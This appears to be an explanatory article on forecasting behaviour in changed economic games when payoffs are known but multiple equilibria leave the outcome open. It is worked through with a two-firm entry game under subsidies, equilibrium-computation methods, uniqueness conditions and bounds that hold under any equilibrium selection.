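# Counterfactual prediction under multiple equilibria after payoffs are estimated

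## Why known payoffs may not determine behavior in a changed game

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A game has players, a set of actions open to each player, and payoffs, which are what each player gains from each combination of actions. Airlines choosing routes and bidders at an auction are playing games in this sense. Machine learning researchers usually call payoffs rewards.

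Much applied work models firms or people as players in a game, infers their payoffs from their behavior, and then predicts how they would behave under a new tax, a new rule or a different set of competitors. This last step is called counterfactual prediction. The observed game is the one that generated the data, and the counterfactual game is the same game after the change. *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (2019) describes structural estimation in economics and inverse reinforcement learning in machine learning as sharing this procedure of learning players' utility functions from their actions and then solving the new game.

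The analyst estimates payoffs from many separate plays of the same kind of game, such as entry decisions on a large number of airline routes. The analyst writes each firm's profit as a formula containing recorded facts (population, income, distance to the firm's hub), the presence of rivals, and a remainder that only the firms see, then looks for the coefficients that best explain which firms entered which routes. *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria* (de Paula 2012) surveys these methods. Even if they recover every payoff exactly, the changed game may have several equilibria, in which case the payoffs do not determine which one the players will reach.

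### An entry game

Two firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market, and each knows the other's payoffs. A firm that stays out earns 0. Alone in the market, firm 1 earns 2 and firm 2 earns 1. If both enter, each earns 3 less than it would alone. The table lists firm 1's payoff first.

| | Firm 2 stays out | Firm 2 enters |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 stays out** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Firm 1 enters** | 2, 0 | −1, −2 |

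A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. It is pure if every player picks a single action, and one can find the pure equilibria by checking each cell of the table. Either firm would gain by entering if both stay out, and by leaving if both enter, so neither of these cells is an equilibrium. If only firm 1 enters, neither firm gains by switching, because firm 1 would fall from 2 to 0 by leaving and firm 2 would fall from 0 to −2 by entering. The same is true if only firm 2 enters, because firm 2 would fall from 1 to 0 by leaving and firm 1 would fall from 0 to −1 by entering. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, each with a single firm in the market.

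There is a third equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each firm enters with some probability. A firm will only randomize if entering and staying out give it the same expected payoff. Let firm 1 enter with probability *p* and firm 2 with probability *q*. Firm 2 expects 1 − 3*p* from entering, which equals its payoff of 0 from staying out when *p* is 1/3. Firm 1 expects 2 − 3*q*, which equals 0 when *q* is 2/3. Firm 1 has the better market but enters less often, because each firm's probability has to make the *other* one indifferent. The probability that both firms enter is 2/9, and so is the probability that neither does.

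These three equilibria make up the game's equilibrium set: all its equilibria at the given payoffs.

Many analysts would drop the mixed-strategy equilibrium because it is unstable, meaning that repeated best responses do not lead back to it after a small disturbance. If firm 1's probability of entry rises slightly above 1/3, firm 2's best response is to stay out, and firm 1's best response is then to enter for sure. But dropping this equilibrium is a judgment about how firms behave, and not all the evidence supports that judgment. Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, studied contractors deciding whether to bid on highway projects in California and found that an equilibrium was more likely to occur if it used mixed strategies.

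### Two subsidies, one forecast

Suppose a government now pays firm 2 a subsidy of 1 to enter. Firm 2's payoff from entering rises to 2 if it is alone and to −1 if firm 1 also enters. Firm 2 would still lose money by joining firm 1, so "only firm 1 enters" and "only firm 2 enters" are both still equilibria. A subsidy of 2.5 makes the payoffs 3.5 and 0.5 instead. Firm 2 then makes money whatever firm 1 does, so it enters. Firm 1 would earn −1 by joining it and stays out, which leaves "only firm 2 enters" as the only equilibrium.

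| Subsidy to firm 2 | Firm 2 earns alone / with rival | Equilibria | Probability that firm 2 enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 / −2 | Only firm 1; only firm 2; mixed (1/3, 2/3) | 0, 1 or 2/3 |
| 1 | 2 / −1 | Only firm 1; only firm 2; mixed (2/3, 2/3) | 0, 1 or 2/3 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 / 0.5 | Only firm 2 | 1 |

The analyst knows the exact payoffs, which are the same in every row, but they are enough to forecast behavior only under the subsidy of 2.5, not under the subsidy of 1. Any subsidy above 2 would make the forecast possible, because firm 2 loses 2 when it shares the market. The cost of the smaller subsidy is also uncertain. It will be 0, 1, or an average of 2/3, depending on the equilibrium, while the larger subsidy will cost 2.5. In the mixed equilibrium, the smaller subsidy fails to raise firm 2's probability of entry as intended. That probability stays at 2/3, while firm 1's doubles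 from 1/3 to 2/3.

How much this matters depends on the question. Both pure equilibria put exactly one firm in the market, so an official who only wants to know whether the town will be served can predict that it will, provided the firms do not randomize. De Paula explains that in any two-firm game where a rival's entry lowers a firm's profit, all pure equilibria for given payoffs have the same number of entrants. Econometricians have used this fact to estimate payoffs from the number of firms in each market, without deciding which equilibrium the firms play. An analyst can therefore know the payoffs exactly without knowing how the firms select an equilibrium.

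It is harder for an official to predict which firm will serve the town than how many firms will. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model where two firms enter and leave over time. Under an entry subsidy, the stable equilibria are mostly similar in how often both firms are active but differ sharply in which firm has the market.

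### The forecast as a weighted sum

To write the forecast down, two more terms are needed. The payoff state is everything that fixes the payoffs in one market, both what the analyst observes (such as population) and what the analyst does not (such as a firm's private knowledge of a good site). The selection rule is the set of probabilities with which the players end up in each equilibrium, given the circumstances of their market. Write *w* for the payoff state after the change, *E*(*w*) for the equilibrium set there, *π*(*a*) for the probability of outcome *a* in equilibrium *π*, and *λ*(*π* | *w*) for the selection rule that will hold after the change. The probability of the outcome in that market is

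$$P(a \mid w) = \sum_{\pi \in E(w)} \lambda(\pi \mid w)\,\pi(a)$$

To forecast across many markets, the analyst averages this sum over the payoff states that the change will produce. Bajari and colleagues use a sum of this form to estimate payoffs and equilibrium selection together. Canen and Song (2020) take its average as the target of a policy forecast in *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models*.

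The payoffs fix two of the three ingredients. Given the payoffs, a computer can in principle find every member of *E*(*w*), and each equilibrium comes with its own *π*(*a*). Nothing in the payoffs fixes *λ*. With the subsidy of 1, the probability that firm 2 enters is

0 × *λ*(only firm 1) + 1 × *λ*(only firm 2) + 2/3 × *λ*(mixed),

which can be any number from 0 to 1. With the subsidy of 2.5 the sum has one term, its weight is 1 by definition, and the selection rule drops out of the problem.

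### Why the old data do not fill the gap

Estimating *λ* as well may not solve the problem. With suitable assumptions, an analyst can often infer from players' observed actions which equilibrium they were in. Aguirregabiria (2009) accepts this in *A Method for Implementing Counterfactual Experiments in Models with Multiple Equilibria*, but points out that the analyst can compute the new game's equilibrium set and still not know which equilibrium the players will choose.

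Suppose that in every recorded market with the payoffs of the first table, firm 1 entered and firm 2 stayed out. One selection rule that fits these records is "firm 1 gets the market whenever that is an equilibrium". Another is "the firms play the equilibrium with the highest joint profit", since firm 1 earns 2 alone and firm 2 would earn only 1. Both rules have precedents. Canen and Song cite applied work that selects the equilibrium most profitable for a particular firm, and joint profit is one of the criteria that Bajari and colleagues tested. If firm 2 now receives a subsidy of 1.5, both pure equilibria survive, because firm 2 would still lose 0.5 by sharing the market, but alone it now earns 2.5. Under the first rule firm 1 still gets the market, while under the joint-profit rule firm 2 does. More records from the observed game would not separate the two rules, because they differ only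 at payoffs that the observed game never had.

*Multiple Equilibria and Selection by Learning in an Applied Setting* (Lee and Pakes, 2009), a study of how banks might redistribute their cash machines after a merger, puts this difficulty first and adds two more. Even if the new payoffs have occurred before, the change may alter the selection rule itself. For example, there may be towns where firm 2 would earn 2.5 alone without any subsidy, and the analyst can look up which firm serves them. But De Paula quotes the game theorist Roger Myerson to the effect that anything that draws players' attention to one equilibrium may lead them all to expect it, and so to play it. A minister who announces a subsidy for firm 2 by name could easily have this effect. Firm 1 reads the news, expects firm 2 to enter, and stays out, although firm 2's profits are no higher than in an unsubsidized town that firm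 1 has always served. De Paula concludes that an estimated selection rule is more likely than other parts of the model to shift with policy.

The remaining difficulty is that outcomes may depend on history the analyst has no record of. Suppose that among 1,000 markets with identical payoffs, firm 1 serves 600 and firm 2 serves 400. Each market may belong to whichever firm leased a site there first, but nobody kept the leases. A selection rule that gives firm 1 a 60 percent chance in every market would then match the average but be wrong for each individual market, where the true probability is 0 or 100 percent. It would also mispredict outcomes in a new group of markets where firm 2 leased first.

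An analyst can still assume that the old selection rule carries over. This may well be reasonable for small changes, and Canen and Song work out what follows from a version of the assumption. But the assumption concerns how players coordinate, so knowing the payoffs exactly does not show whether it is true.

### What kind of change, and in which market

A game can change in several quite different ways. Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, set out what an analyst has to specify, and the entry game helps illustrate their main categories.

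The mildest change alters observed conditions and leaves the payoff formula alone. Canen and Song cite one study that raised market size by 10 percent. If the formula ties profit to population, the analyst puts in the new population and calculates the new payoffs. To model a change to the payoffs themselves, such as the subsidies above, the analyst adds an amount to a player's payoff for taking a certain action. The distinction depends partly on how the analyst expresses the change in the formula. Canen and Song note that a policy that sets a coefficient to zero is equivalent to one that sets the variable it multiplies to zero.

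A policy can also add or remove actions. If a regulator bars firm 1 from the market, firm 2 enters and earns 1, so only one equilibrium remains. But removing an option does not always settle the prediction. Canen and Song mention a study of what would happen if the government abolished a welfare program, which would remove the option of taking part. The old data show how often people chose the program, but those frequencies do not simply carry over to a world without it.

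The old data are least informative when the set of players changes. Suppose a third firm appears that would earn 1.5 alone, and each rival still reduces an entrant's payoff by 3. Assuming the same reduction is already an extrapolation, of a kind Kline and Tamer describe as the obvious one for a formula like this. Any one of the three firms entering alone is now a pure equilibrium. Data from two-firm markets may show how often firm 1 or firm 2 is the one to enter, but they contain no case of the third firm entering alone.

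Kline and Tamer also let the analyst change the notion of equilibrium. Nash equilibrium may be a reasonable assumption for firms that have had years to adjust to one another, but too strong in the first months of an unfamiliar policy. A weaker notion generally admits more outcomes, so the sum above has more terms and *λ* must be specified for more outcomes.

The forecast also depends on whether the market is new or has a known history. If a regulator opens routes that nobody has flown, the analyst needs the selection rule for markets of that type. If the regulator instead subsidizes firm 2 in a town that firm 1 has served for ten years, and the analyst knows the past play, the analyst needs the selection probabilities *given* that past, which may be very different.

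With the subsidy of 2.5, the earlier outcome affects only how much changes. If firm 1 was in the market, firm 2 replaces it. If firm 2 was already there, the government pays 2.5 and the market stays the same. With the subsidy of 1, most people would guess that an established firm 1 stays. That guess is sensible, but it relies on a belief about inertia, since firm 2 taking over is equally an equilibrium under the same payoffs.

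*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) formally analyzes a game in which a worker decides whether to go to university and an automated system decides whether to hire the worker. The game has three kinds of equilibria, worth 5, 4 and 3.5 to the worker. If we observe that the worker went to university, we can rule out the kind worth 5, in which workers never go. Past play can therefore narrow the set of equilibria in the observed game, but its implications for a changed game depend on a further choice, for which the paper describes two principles.

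Under the first approach, the analyst solves the changed game afresh, without using past equilibrium play. Under the second, the analyst keeps as much as possible of what was known about the players' strategies and recomputes only those that the change affects. The paper mostly uses the first approach, citing simplicity and consistency with earlier work, but acknowledges that it can discard relevant information. It is unclear how much the second would help in the entry game, because each firm's decision depends on the other's, so a subsidy to one affects both.

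The same paper distinguishes changes that players know about when they choose their strategies from changes that come afterwards. If the government announces the subsidy only after both firms have committed to their strategies, they carry out those strategies and the new equilibrium set is irrelevant. *Counterfactual prediction in complete information games* (Jun and Pinkse, 2020) likewise defines several types of counterfactual before comparing ways to settle on a single prediction.

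### Other reasons a forecast can be uncertain

Forecasts from estimated games are uncertain for several reasons that are easy to confuse. Kline and Tamer distinguish four unknowns, including the multiplicity of equilibria.

Predictions can also be uncertain because the analyst does not observe part of the payoff state. Suppose firm 2 would earn 1 from entering alone in some towns and −1 in others, for reasons missing from the data, and firm 1 will not enter any of them, perhaps because the regulator has barred it. Each town then has a unique equilibrium, but the analyst can still give only a probability that firm 2 enters a randomly chosen town. This is ordinary randomness, with a distribution that the analyst can estimate.

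The payoffs may also be uncertain in a way that more data of the same kind would not resolve. The identified set of a quantity is the set of all its values that fit the data and the assumptions equally well. Suppose the identified set for the cost of a rival's presence, which has been 3 so far, runs from 2.5 to 4. Under the subsidy of 2.5, firm 2 earns 3.5 minus that cost when it shares the market. If the cost is below 3.5, firm 2 enters whether or not firm 1 does, and the equilibrium is unique, but if the cost is above 3.5, firm 2 stays out when firm 1 enters, and both pure equilibria return. Better knowledge of the payoffs could therefore settle the forecast under this subsidy. Under the subsidy of 1, firm 2 loses money by sharing the market at every cost in the range, so even knowing the exact cost would still leave two pure equilibria and a mixed one.

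The remaining unknown is sampling error, since the analyst estimates the identified set less precisely with 200 markets than with 20,000. More data reduce sampling error but not the multiplicity of equilibria. The two are easily confused in practice, because an analyst who picks one equilibrium of the changed game and computes a confidence interval around its outcome may get a very narrow interval. That interval reflects only uncertainty about the payoffs, given the chosen equilibrium. In the entry game with the subsidy of 1 and plentiful data, one analyst could report that firm 2 will almost certainly enter and another that it almost certainly will not, and both would have done the statistics correctly.

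## How many equilibria a changed game has and how far their predictions differ

How much it matters if two analysts choose different equilibria depends on how many equilibria the changed game has and how much their outcomes differ. To measure this, an analyst has to find all the equilibria, which is usually much harder than finding one.

### Finding every equilibrium of a small game

Checking every combination of actions, as in the entry game, is still practical in somewhat larger games. Ten firms deciding whether to enter have only 1,024 possible combinations, and Lee and Pakes use this method for the banks they study. It finds every pure-strategy equilibrium but no mixed-strategy ones.

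To find mixed equilibria, the analyst guesses which actions each player uses with positive probability, solves the indifference equations as before, and checks that no unused action would give a higher payoff. With three or more players, the equations contain products of the rivals' probabilities and may have several solutions. The number of possible guesses also grows quickly, and with two players and ten actions each, the analyst has more than a million combinations to try.

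According to *Equilibrium computation*, the documentation for the game-solving software Gambit, one routine for two-player games returns a finite list of equilibria from which the analyst can reconstruct the entire set. For larger games, another routine divides the space of mixed strategies into smaller and smaller cells until each holds one equilibrium or none, but it caps the number of cells and may stop early. Turocy (2007) describes an algorithm that finds all isolated equilibria of a finite game by solving polynomial equations.

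Other methods follow a path, in which the analyst changes the payoffs until the game has a single equilibrium, then gradually changes them back while tracking the solution. To solve the entry game with a subsidy of 1, for example, we could start from a subsidy of 3, where only firm 2 enters. That outcome remains an equilibrium as the subsidy falls to 1, and a program could stop there and report it.

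If the program continues, the subsidy turns into a tax, and at a tax of 1, firm 2 just breaks even if it enters alone. The path then bends back through the mixed equilibria and reaches the subsidy of 1 a second time, where each firm enters with probability 2/3. At a subsidy of 2 the path bends again, into the equilibrium where only firm 1 enters, and then reaches the subsidy of 1 a third time.

All three equilibria lie on one path here, but in other games some lie on separate paths. *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players*, a Gambit tutorial, warns that this technique may find several equilibria but not all of them, and that the result depends on how the analyst altered the payoffs. A later section covers following a path from the equilibrium seen in the data as a way to make a prediction. In games where one player's action makes the same action more attractive to others,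 the analyst can compute the highest and lowest equilibria directly, without finding those in between.

### Solvers that return one equilibrium

Many policy questions concern firms that enter, invest and leave over many years. Economists usually model these firms with Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's strategy depends only on the current state of the market, such as which firms are active, and no firm gains by deviating in any state. The payoff from an action includes the value of the state it leads to, which depends on what rivals will do there.

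*On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) proves that finding even one Markov perfect equilibrium is PPAD-complete, as is finding one Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game. Computer scientists generally believe that no fast algorithm solves every problem of this kind.

Applied researchers often compute one equilibrium and stop. They commonly guess the value of each position, work out how firms would behave given those values, update the values, and repeat until the values stop changing. Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning (2015), in *Recursive Lexicographical Search*, point out that this procedure may never converge. They also quote Ulrich Doraszelski and Ariel Pakes's observation that "any algorithm which computes an equilibrium implicitly selects an equilibrium".

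In the entry game, the equilibrium a program selects can depend on something as arbitrary as the order in which it updates the firms' decisions. With the subsidy of 1, each firm earns 2 alone and loses 1 if both enter. If the program starts with both firms out and updates firm 1 first, firm 1 enters, firm 2 stays out, and the forecast is that firm 1 serves the town. If it updates firm 2 first, the forecast is that firm 2 serves the town. If it updates both at once, both firms enter, then both leave, and the cycle repeats forever.

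Newton's method, which solves the equilibrium equations directly, can also select an equilibrium in a way the analyst did not intend. Jason Blevins and Youngjae Jeong explain why in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*. If two firms have identical payoffs and the starting guess treats them alike, every later guess will too, so the program can only reach an equilibrium in which the firms behave identically. Setting every value to zero, the obvious default, is such a starting guess.

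### A search over 100 million parameter combinations

Blevins and Jeong ran a very large search for equilibria in a model of two identical firms. An active firm earns a steady profit, which is lower when its rival is also active. A firm pays a cost to enter and receives a scrap value when it leaves. Each firm gets opportunities to enter or leave at random times, so the two never decide at the same moment. At each opportunity, the firm alone sees a random gain or loss attached to each of its options.

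They drew 100 million combinations of six parameters: the monopoly profit, the loss from a rival's presence, the entry cost, the scrap value, the discount rate and the frequency of decisions. For each, they ran Newton's method from 5,000 starting points. They searched further when the results looked wrong, such as when they found an even number of equilibria, since games of this kind almost always have an odd number. Even so, when they call an equilibrium unique, they mean that the search found only one, because no method they could use guarantees finding them all.

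The search found one equilibrium in 96.69 percent of cases and three in 3.30 percent. Fewer than 2,000 cases had five or seven. These percentages depend on the ranges from which Blevins and Jeong drew the parameter values, which include many markets where the firms have little reason for conflict. They found several equilibria in 16 percent of the markets that met three conditions: the market cannot profitably support both firms, the firms discount the future by at most 5 percent a year, and each firm can reconsider its decision at least once a decade on average.

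If the market cannot support both firms, each will want to stay only if it expects the other to leave, and either expectation can be self-fulfilling. High entry costs and low scrap values strengthen this effect, because a firm that is hard to dislodge has effectively committed itself to staying. Multiple equilibria are most common when firms make decisions at an intermediate frequency, because firms that rarely decide hardly react to each other and firms that decide constantly cannot commit to anything.

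Of the cases with several equilibria, 99.49 percent had exactly three. Two are stable and mirror each other, one favoring firm 1 and the other firm 2. In the third, which is unstable, the firms behave identically. Stable here means that repeatedly updating values from a nearby point leads back to the equilibrium, which differs slightly from the best-response definition used earlier. The entry game with a subsidy of 1 has the same pattern. An analyst who runs Newton's method from a default symmetric guess will therefore nearly always get the unstable equilibrium when there are several.

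### What an entry subsidy does to the forecast

Blevins and Jeong then took 10,000 of the cases with several equilibria and lowered both firms' entry costs with subsidies of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, on a scale where entry costs ran up to 5. They assumed each market had been in the stable equilibrium favoring firm 1 before the subsidy, and computed all the equilibria they could find after it.

The last three columns of the table give the median gap between the highest and lowest predictions in cases where several equilibria remained. The gaps are in shares of time, so 0.13 means 13 percentage points.

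| Subsidy | Cases still with several equilibria | Time with both firms active, all equilibria | Time with both firms active, stable equilibria | Time with firm 1 active, stable equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86% | 0.129 | 0 | 0.804 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.132 | 0 | 0.802 |
| 1 | 53% | 0.137 | 0 | 0.804 |

Larger subsidies leave fewer markets with multiple equilibria, but in those markets the equilibria differ about as much as before. Two analysts could agree on the payoffs, the subsidy and which firm dominates today, and still differ by 80 percentage points on how often firm 1 will be active. They would typically agree on how often the market will have two firms, provided both rule out the unstable equilibrium. If one does not, they could also differ on how often there will be two firms, by about 13 points in the median case.

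The zeros follow from the model's symmetry. The two stable equilibria are the same except that the firms' names are exchanged, so any quantity that doesn't depend on which firm is which, such as the number of active firms or total profit, must be equal in both. The exceptions are rare markets with a third stable equilibrium that is not a mirror image of either of the other two. In those markets, the predicted time with both firms active can differ by as much as 0.34 between equilibria.

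Real firms are seldom identical, and Blevins and Jeong caution that totals can differ across equilibria when firms are not identical. In the original entry game, for example, total profit is 2 if firm 1 serves the town and 1 if firm 2 does. De Paula's result about the number of entrants does not require identical firms, but it concerns pure equilibria of a one-shot game. An analyst studying a dynamic market with unequal firms would have to compute each total of interest in every equilibrium before assuming that it is the same in all of them.

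### Games with hundreds of millions of equilibria

Iskhakov and colleagues found all the equilibria of a different model, of which there were a great many. Their method works for directional games, in which part of the state can only move one way. In their main example, two firms compete on price and can each buy the latest production technology, whose running cost falls over time and never rises.

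The program starts at the final stage, where costs have reached their minimum, and finds every equilibrium there. It then works backward, solving each earlier stage for every combination of equilibria in the later stages. In the version where both firms decide on investment simultaneously, each stage has one, three or five equilibria, but the combinations multiply across stages. The whole game has 127 equilibria with three possible cost levels, 46,707 with four, and 192,736,405 with five. A laptop took 45 minutes to enumerate the equilibria of the five-level game.

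In some equilibria one firm earns the full monopoly profit, and in another neither firm earns anything, so even total profit is undetermined. But if the firms take turns to invest and the technology is certain to improve every period, there is exactly one equilibrium.

Path-following would miss many of these equilibria. Iskhakov and colleagues added random shocks to investment costs in a version where firms take turns, and found a single equilibrium when the shocks were large. As they shrank the shocks, the path from that equilibrium split repeatedly, and new paths appeared that were not connected to it. The exhaustive method does not cover ordinary entry and exit games like Blevins and Jeong's, because a firm that enters can later leave and return the market to an earlier state.

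The number of equilibria can also vary a lot within one model. Blevins and Jeong cite work by Besanko and colleagues (2010) on firms that become more efficient with experience but can forget what they learned. In that model, multiple equilibria occur mostly where learning and forgetting roughly balance, and the equilibrium is unique if forgetting never happens or is certain. A policy that changed how quickly firms gain experience could therefore create or remove multiple equilibria.

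### Proving that there is only one equilibrium

Analysts can sometimes prove without searching that the changed game has only one equilibrium, in which case they need no selection rule. Blevins and Jeong do this with a contraction argument. Any guess about what each market position is worth to each firm implies how the firms will behave, and that behavior implies new values. An equilibrium is a guess that this updating leaves unchanged, and they prove that there is only one.

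Suppose updating always brings any two guesses closer together, say to at most 90 percent of their previous distance. Then there cannot be two different equilibria, because updating would leave both unchanged and the distance between them would not shrink. Discounting helps bring guesses together because it reduces the weight of future values. The firms' reactions to each other work against this, because a change in one firm's values changes its behavior, which changes the other firm's values.

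Blevins and Jeong turn this into a condition that an analyst can check by arithmetic. For two firms that decide equally often, with the usual logit distribution of random gains and losses, it is

$$\rho > \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\,(U + \lambda\Psi)}$$

Here *ρ* is the discount rate, *λ* is the number of decisions a year (not the selection rule), *U* is the largest difference in profit between market positions, and *Ψ* is the entry cost plus the scrap value. Suppose monopoly profit is 2, a rival's presence reduces it to 0, the entry cost is 2, the scrap value is 1, and there is one decision a year. The condition then requires a discount rate above 158 percent. Blevins and Jeong found a unique equilibrium at 5 percent, so the condition is far stricter than necessary. It holds in only 1 percent of the cases in which their search found a unique equilibrium.

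They get a much more useful condition when a firm can recover its entire entry cost on leaving. With logit shocks and two identical firms, the equilibrium is then unique at any discount rate if the profit lost to a rival is less than 3.68 times the number of decisions a year. Suppose this loss is 3.5 in the market above and the discount rate is 5 percent. The market has several equilibria, since Blevins and Jeong find that multiple equilibria begin at a loss of about 3.1. A subsidy of 1 lowers the entry cost to 1, which equals the scrap value, so firms can now recover the full cost. Because 3.5 is below 3.68, the subsidized market has only one equilibrium. The firms behave identically in that equilibrium, so the analyst can predict that neither will dominate in the long run, even if one dominates now.

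The analyst has to check the condition at the parameters that will hold after the policy. The estimated parameters in this example fail it, but that is not a problem. Uniqueness in the observed game does not guarantee uniqueness in the changed one. For example, a policy that raised the loss caused by a rival from 3 to 3.5 would give the unsubsidized market several equilibria instead of one.

Of the 10,000 markets in the subsidy experiment, 9,090 had an entry cost above the scrap value, so a subsidy could close the gap. With the subsidy, the condition that guarantees a unique equilibrium held in 61 percent of these markets, and the search found only one equilibrium in 78 percent. For the 17 percent where the search found one equilibrium but the condition failed, there is good numerical evidence of uniqueness but no proof. In the remaining 1,977 markets, the median difference in firm 1's predicted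 active time across stable equilibria was 0.82.

Uniqueness results for other dynamic games usually require strong assumptions. According to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), for example, the equilibrium is unique if the game ends at a known date, the firms start out identical, and only one firm can invest in each period. Dropping any one of these assumptions can allow multiple equilibria.

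Another approach is to exclude some equilibria by assumption and prove that the rest make the same prediction. *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* (Abbring, Campbell and Yang, 2026) studies a market with at most two firms whose technology improves over time. It considers only equilibria in which identical firms use the same strategy and a firm never leaves while a rival with worse technology stays. If entry is costly, the market develops the same way in all of these equilibria. Computing one takes about 10 seconds in the paper's policy example.

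Abbring and colleagues argue for the restriction because more profitable firms survive more often in the data. The restriction seems reasonable for many markets, but it is still an assumption about equilibrium selection. The requirement that identical firms use the same strategy is more questionable, because in the entry game with a subsidy of 1 it would select the unstable mixed equilibrium. They also note that their uniqueness result does not directly extend to markets with more than two firms when the firms' technologies differ.

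## Bounds that hold whichever equilibrium is played

An analyst who cannot prove that the changed game has a single equilibrium can still forecast without a selection rule by reporting the lowest and highest outcomes that any equilibrium allows. For a single town, this range may be too wide to help. In the entry game with a subsidy of 1, the probability that firm 2 enters could be anything from 0 to 1. Across many towns, the range is often much narrower because in some of them every equilibrium gives the same outcome.

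### Building the bounds

Suppose the government offers the subsidy in many towns with different payoffs. The analyst draws a payoff state from the distribution expected under the subsidy, finds its equilibrium set, and records the lowest and highest probability that firm 2 enters. After many draws, the analyst averages the lowest values and the highest values separately.

| Share of towns | Equilibria | Lowest probability that firm 2 enters | Highest |
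|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Only firm 2 enters | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | Only firm 1; only firm 2; mixed | 0 | 1 |
| 45% | Only firm 1 enters | 0 | 0 |

The average of the lowest values is 30 percent and the average of the highest is 55 percent. Firm 2's entry rate therefore lies between 30 and 55 percent, whichever equilibrium the firms play in the contested towns. In the notation of the earlier forecast formula, these outcome bounds are

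$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\pi \in E(w)} \pi(a)\Big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\pi \in E(w)} \pi(a)\Big]$$

where the average runs over payoff states *w*. The selection rule *λ* no longer appears. The analyst does not need to try out different selection rules, because a weighted average of equilibrium probabilities can never lie below the lowest of them or above the highest.

If the data do not determine the payoffs uniquely, the analyst repeats the calculation for every payoff value in the identified set, then takes the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound. For example, if one value gives 30 to 55 percent, another gives 22 to 50 percent, and the others give bounds between these, the analyst reports 22 to 55 percent, even though no single payoff value produces that whole range.

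Bounds are sharp if every value inside them could occur under the assumptions. In the table, an entry rate of 40 percent would occur if firm 2 took two fifths of the contested towns, and other shares of those towns would produce every other rate from 30 to 55 percent. A range of 20 to 60 percent would be valid, since it contains the true rate, but it would not be sharp.

Kline and Tamer prove that bounds built this way are sharp relative to the identified set of payoffs, and sharp relative to the data if the identified set is sharp. Their theorem applies to an analyst who uses the data only to learn payoffs. An analyst who also uses the records of which firm served which town may be able to narrow the bounds.

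Adding the bounds on separate outcomes can give too wide a bound on their total, so it is better to bound the total directly. In the table, firm 1's entry rate is at most 70 percent and firm 2's is at most 55 percent, which add up to 125 percent. But if the firms play pure equilibria, each town has exactly one firm, so the two rates must sum to 100 percent.

### What must happen and what could happen

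Kline and Tamer also calculate the share of markets in which an outcome must happen, because it occurs in every equilibrium, and the share in which it could happen, because it occurs in at least one. Firm 2 must enter for certain in 30 percent of the towns and could do so in 55 percent. These shares match the bounds on its entry rate because its lowest and highest entry probabilities in each town happen to be 0 or 1.

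The two kinds of bounds can differ when firms randomize. Suppose an official wants to know whether the towns will have service. In the contested towns, both pure equilibria guarantee it, but in the mixed equilibrium each firm enters with probability 2/3, so there is a 1/9 chance that neither does. Service is therefore certain in 75 percent of towns whichever equilibrium is played, and in all of them if the contested towns play pure equilibria. The average probability of service is at least 75% + 25% × 8/9, or about 97 percent, so an official who read the 75 percent as the lowest possible rate of service would greatly underestimate it.

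The mixed equilibrium matters even more for profits. Each pure equilibrium of a contested town gives the firms a total profit of 2, while in the mixed equilibrium each firm expects 0, the same as from staying out. Expected total profit therefore lies between 0 and 2 if the analyst keeps the mixed equilibrium, and is exactly 2 if the analyst drops it as unstable.

### Kline and Tamer's procedure

Kline and Tamer combine the four unknowns described earlier in what they call a counterfactual predictive distribution set. With multiple equilibria, the prediction for one payoff state is a set of possible outcomes. Unobserved differences between markets lead to a distribution over such sets, like the one in the table above. Uncertainty about payoffs leads to a set of these distributions, and a Bayesian posterior expresses the sampling error in that set.

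The procedure starts from an identified set of payoffs, which can come from any existing estimation method. The analyst then specifies the changed game, including any new players, and the outcome of interest, which can be entry, profits, the cost of a subsidy or a measure of welfare.

Being able to change the notion of equilibrium, as mentioned earlier, also helps when the changed game has no pure equilibrium, which can happen even if the observed game always had one. Kline and Tamer give an example with an odd number of firms in a circle, each of which profits from entering only if the next firm stays out. With three firms, if firm 1 enters, firm 2 must be out, so firm 3 must be in, so firm 1 must be out, which is a contradiction. Assuming that firm 1 stays out leads to a similar contradiction.

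They particularly recommend correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint actions such that each player, told only its own action, wants to follow it. Any mixture of Nash equilibria is a correlated equilibrium, so the analyst does not have to find the Nash equilibria or consider ways of mixing them. The conditions are linear inequalities in the probabilities of the joint actions, so linear programming can find the bounds.

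The drawback of correlated equilibrium is that it may allow additional outcomes. In a contested town, the expected number of entrants is between 1 and 4/3 across the Nash equilibria. Now suppose a mediator picks "only firm 1 enters" with probability 1/4, "only firm 2 enters" with probability 1/4, and "both enter" with probability 1/2. A firm told to enter infers that its rival will also enter with probability 2/3, and expects a payoff of 2 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 0, so it has no reason to disobey. A firm told to stay out knows that its rival will enter, and would lose 1 if it entered too. This arrangement produces 1.5 entrants on average, and another produces only 0.8, so the range widens to 0.8–1.5.

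Estimation error is a further problem because the equilibrium set can jump when payoffs change slightly. In the entry game, "only firm 1 enters" stops being an equilibrium when the subsidy passes 2. A tiny error in the estimated payoffs can therefore raise the lower bound for one town from 0 to 1, which is also the upper bound.

Kline and Tamer show that if payoff states vary continuously, these jumps have little effect on the estimates for a population of towns, because a small error in the payoff estimates affects only the few towns near a boundary. If 2 percent of towns are that close, the bounds on firm 2's entry rate can move by at most 2 percentage points, and this share shrinks toward zero as the payoff estimates improve. The estimated bounds converge to the true ones as the data grow, provided the estimated identified set of payoffs also converges to the true set. This result does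 not help an analyst forecast a single town close to a boundary.

### Airline routes without some of their carriers

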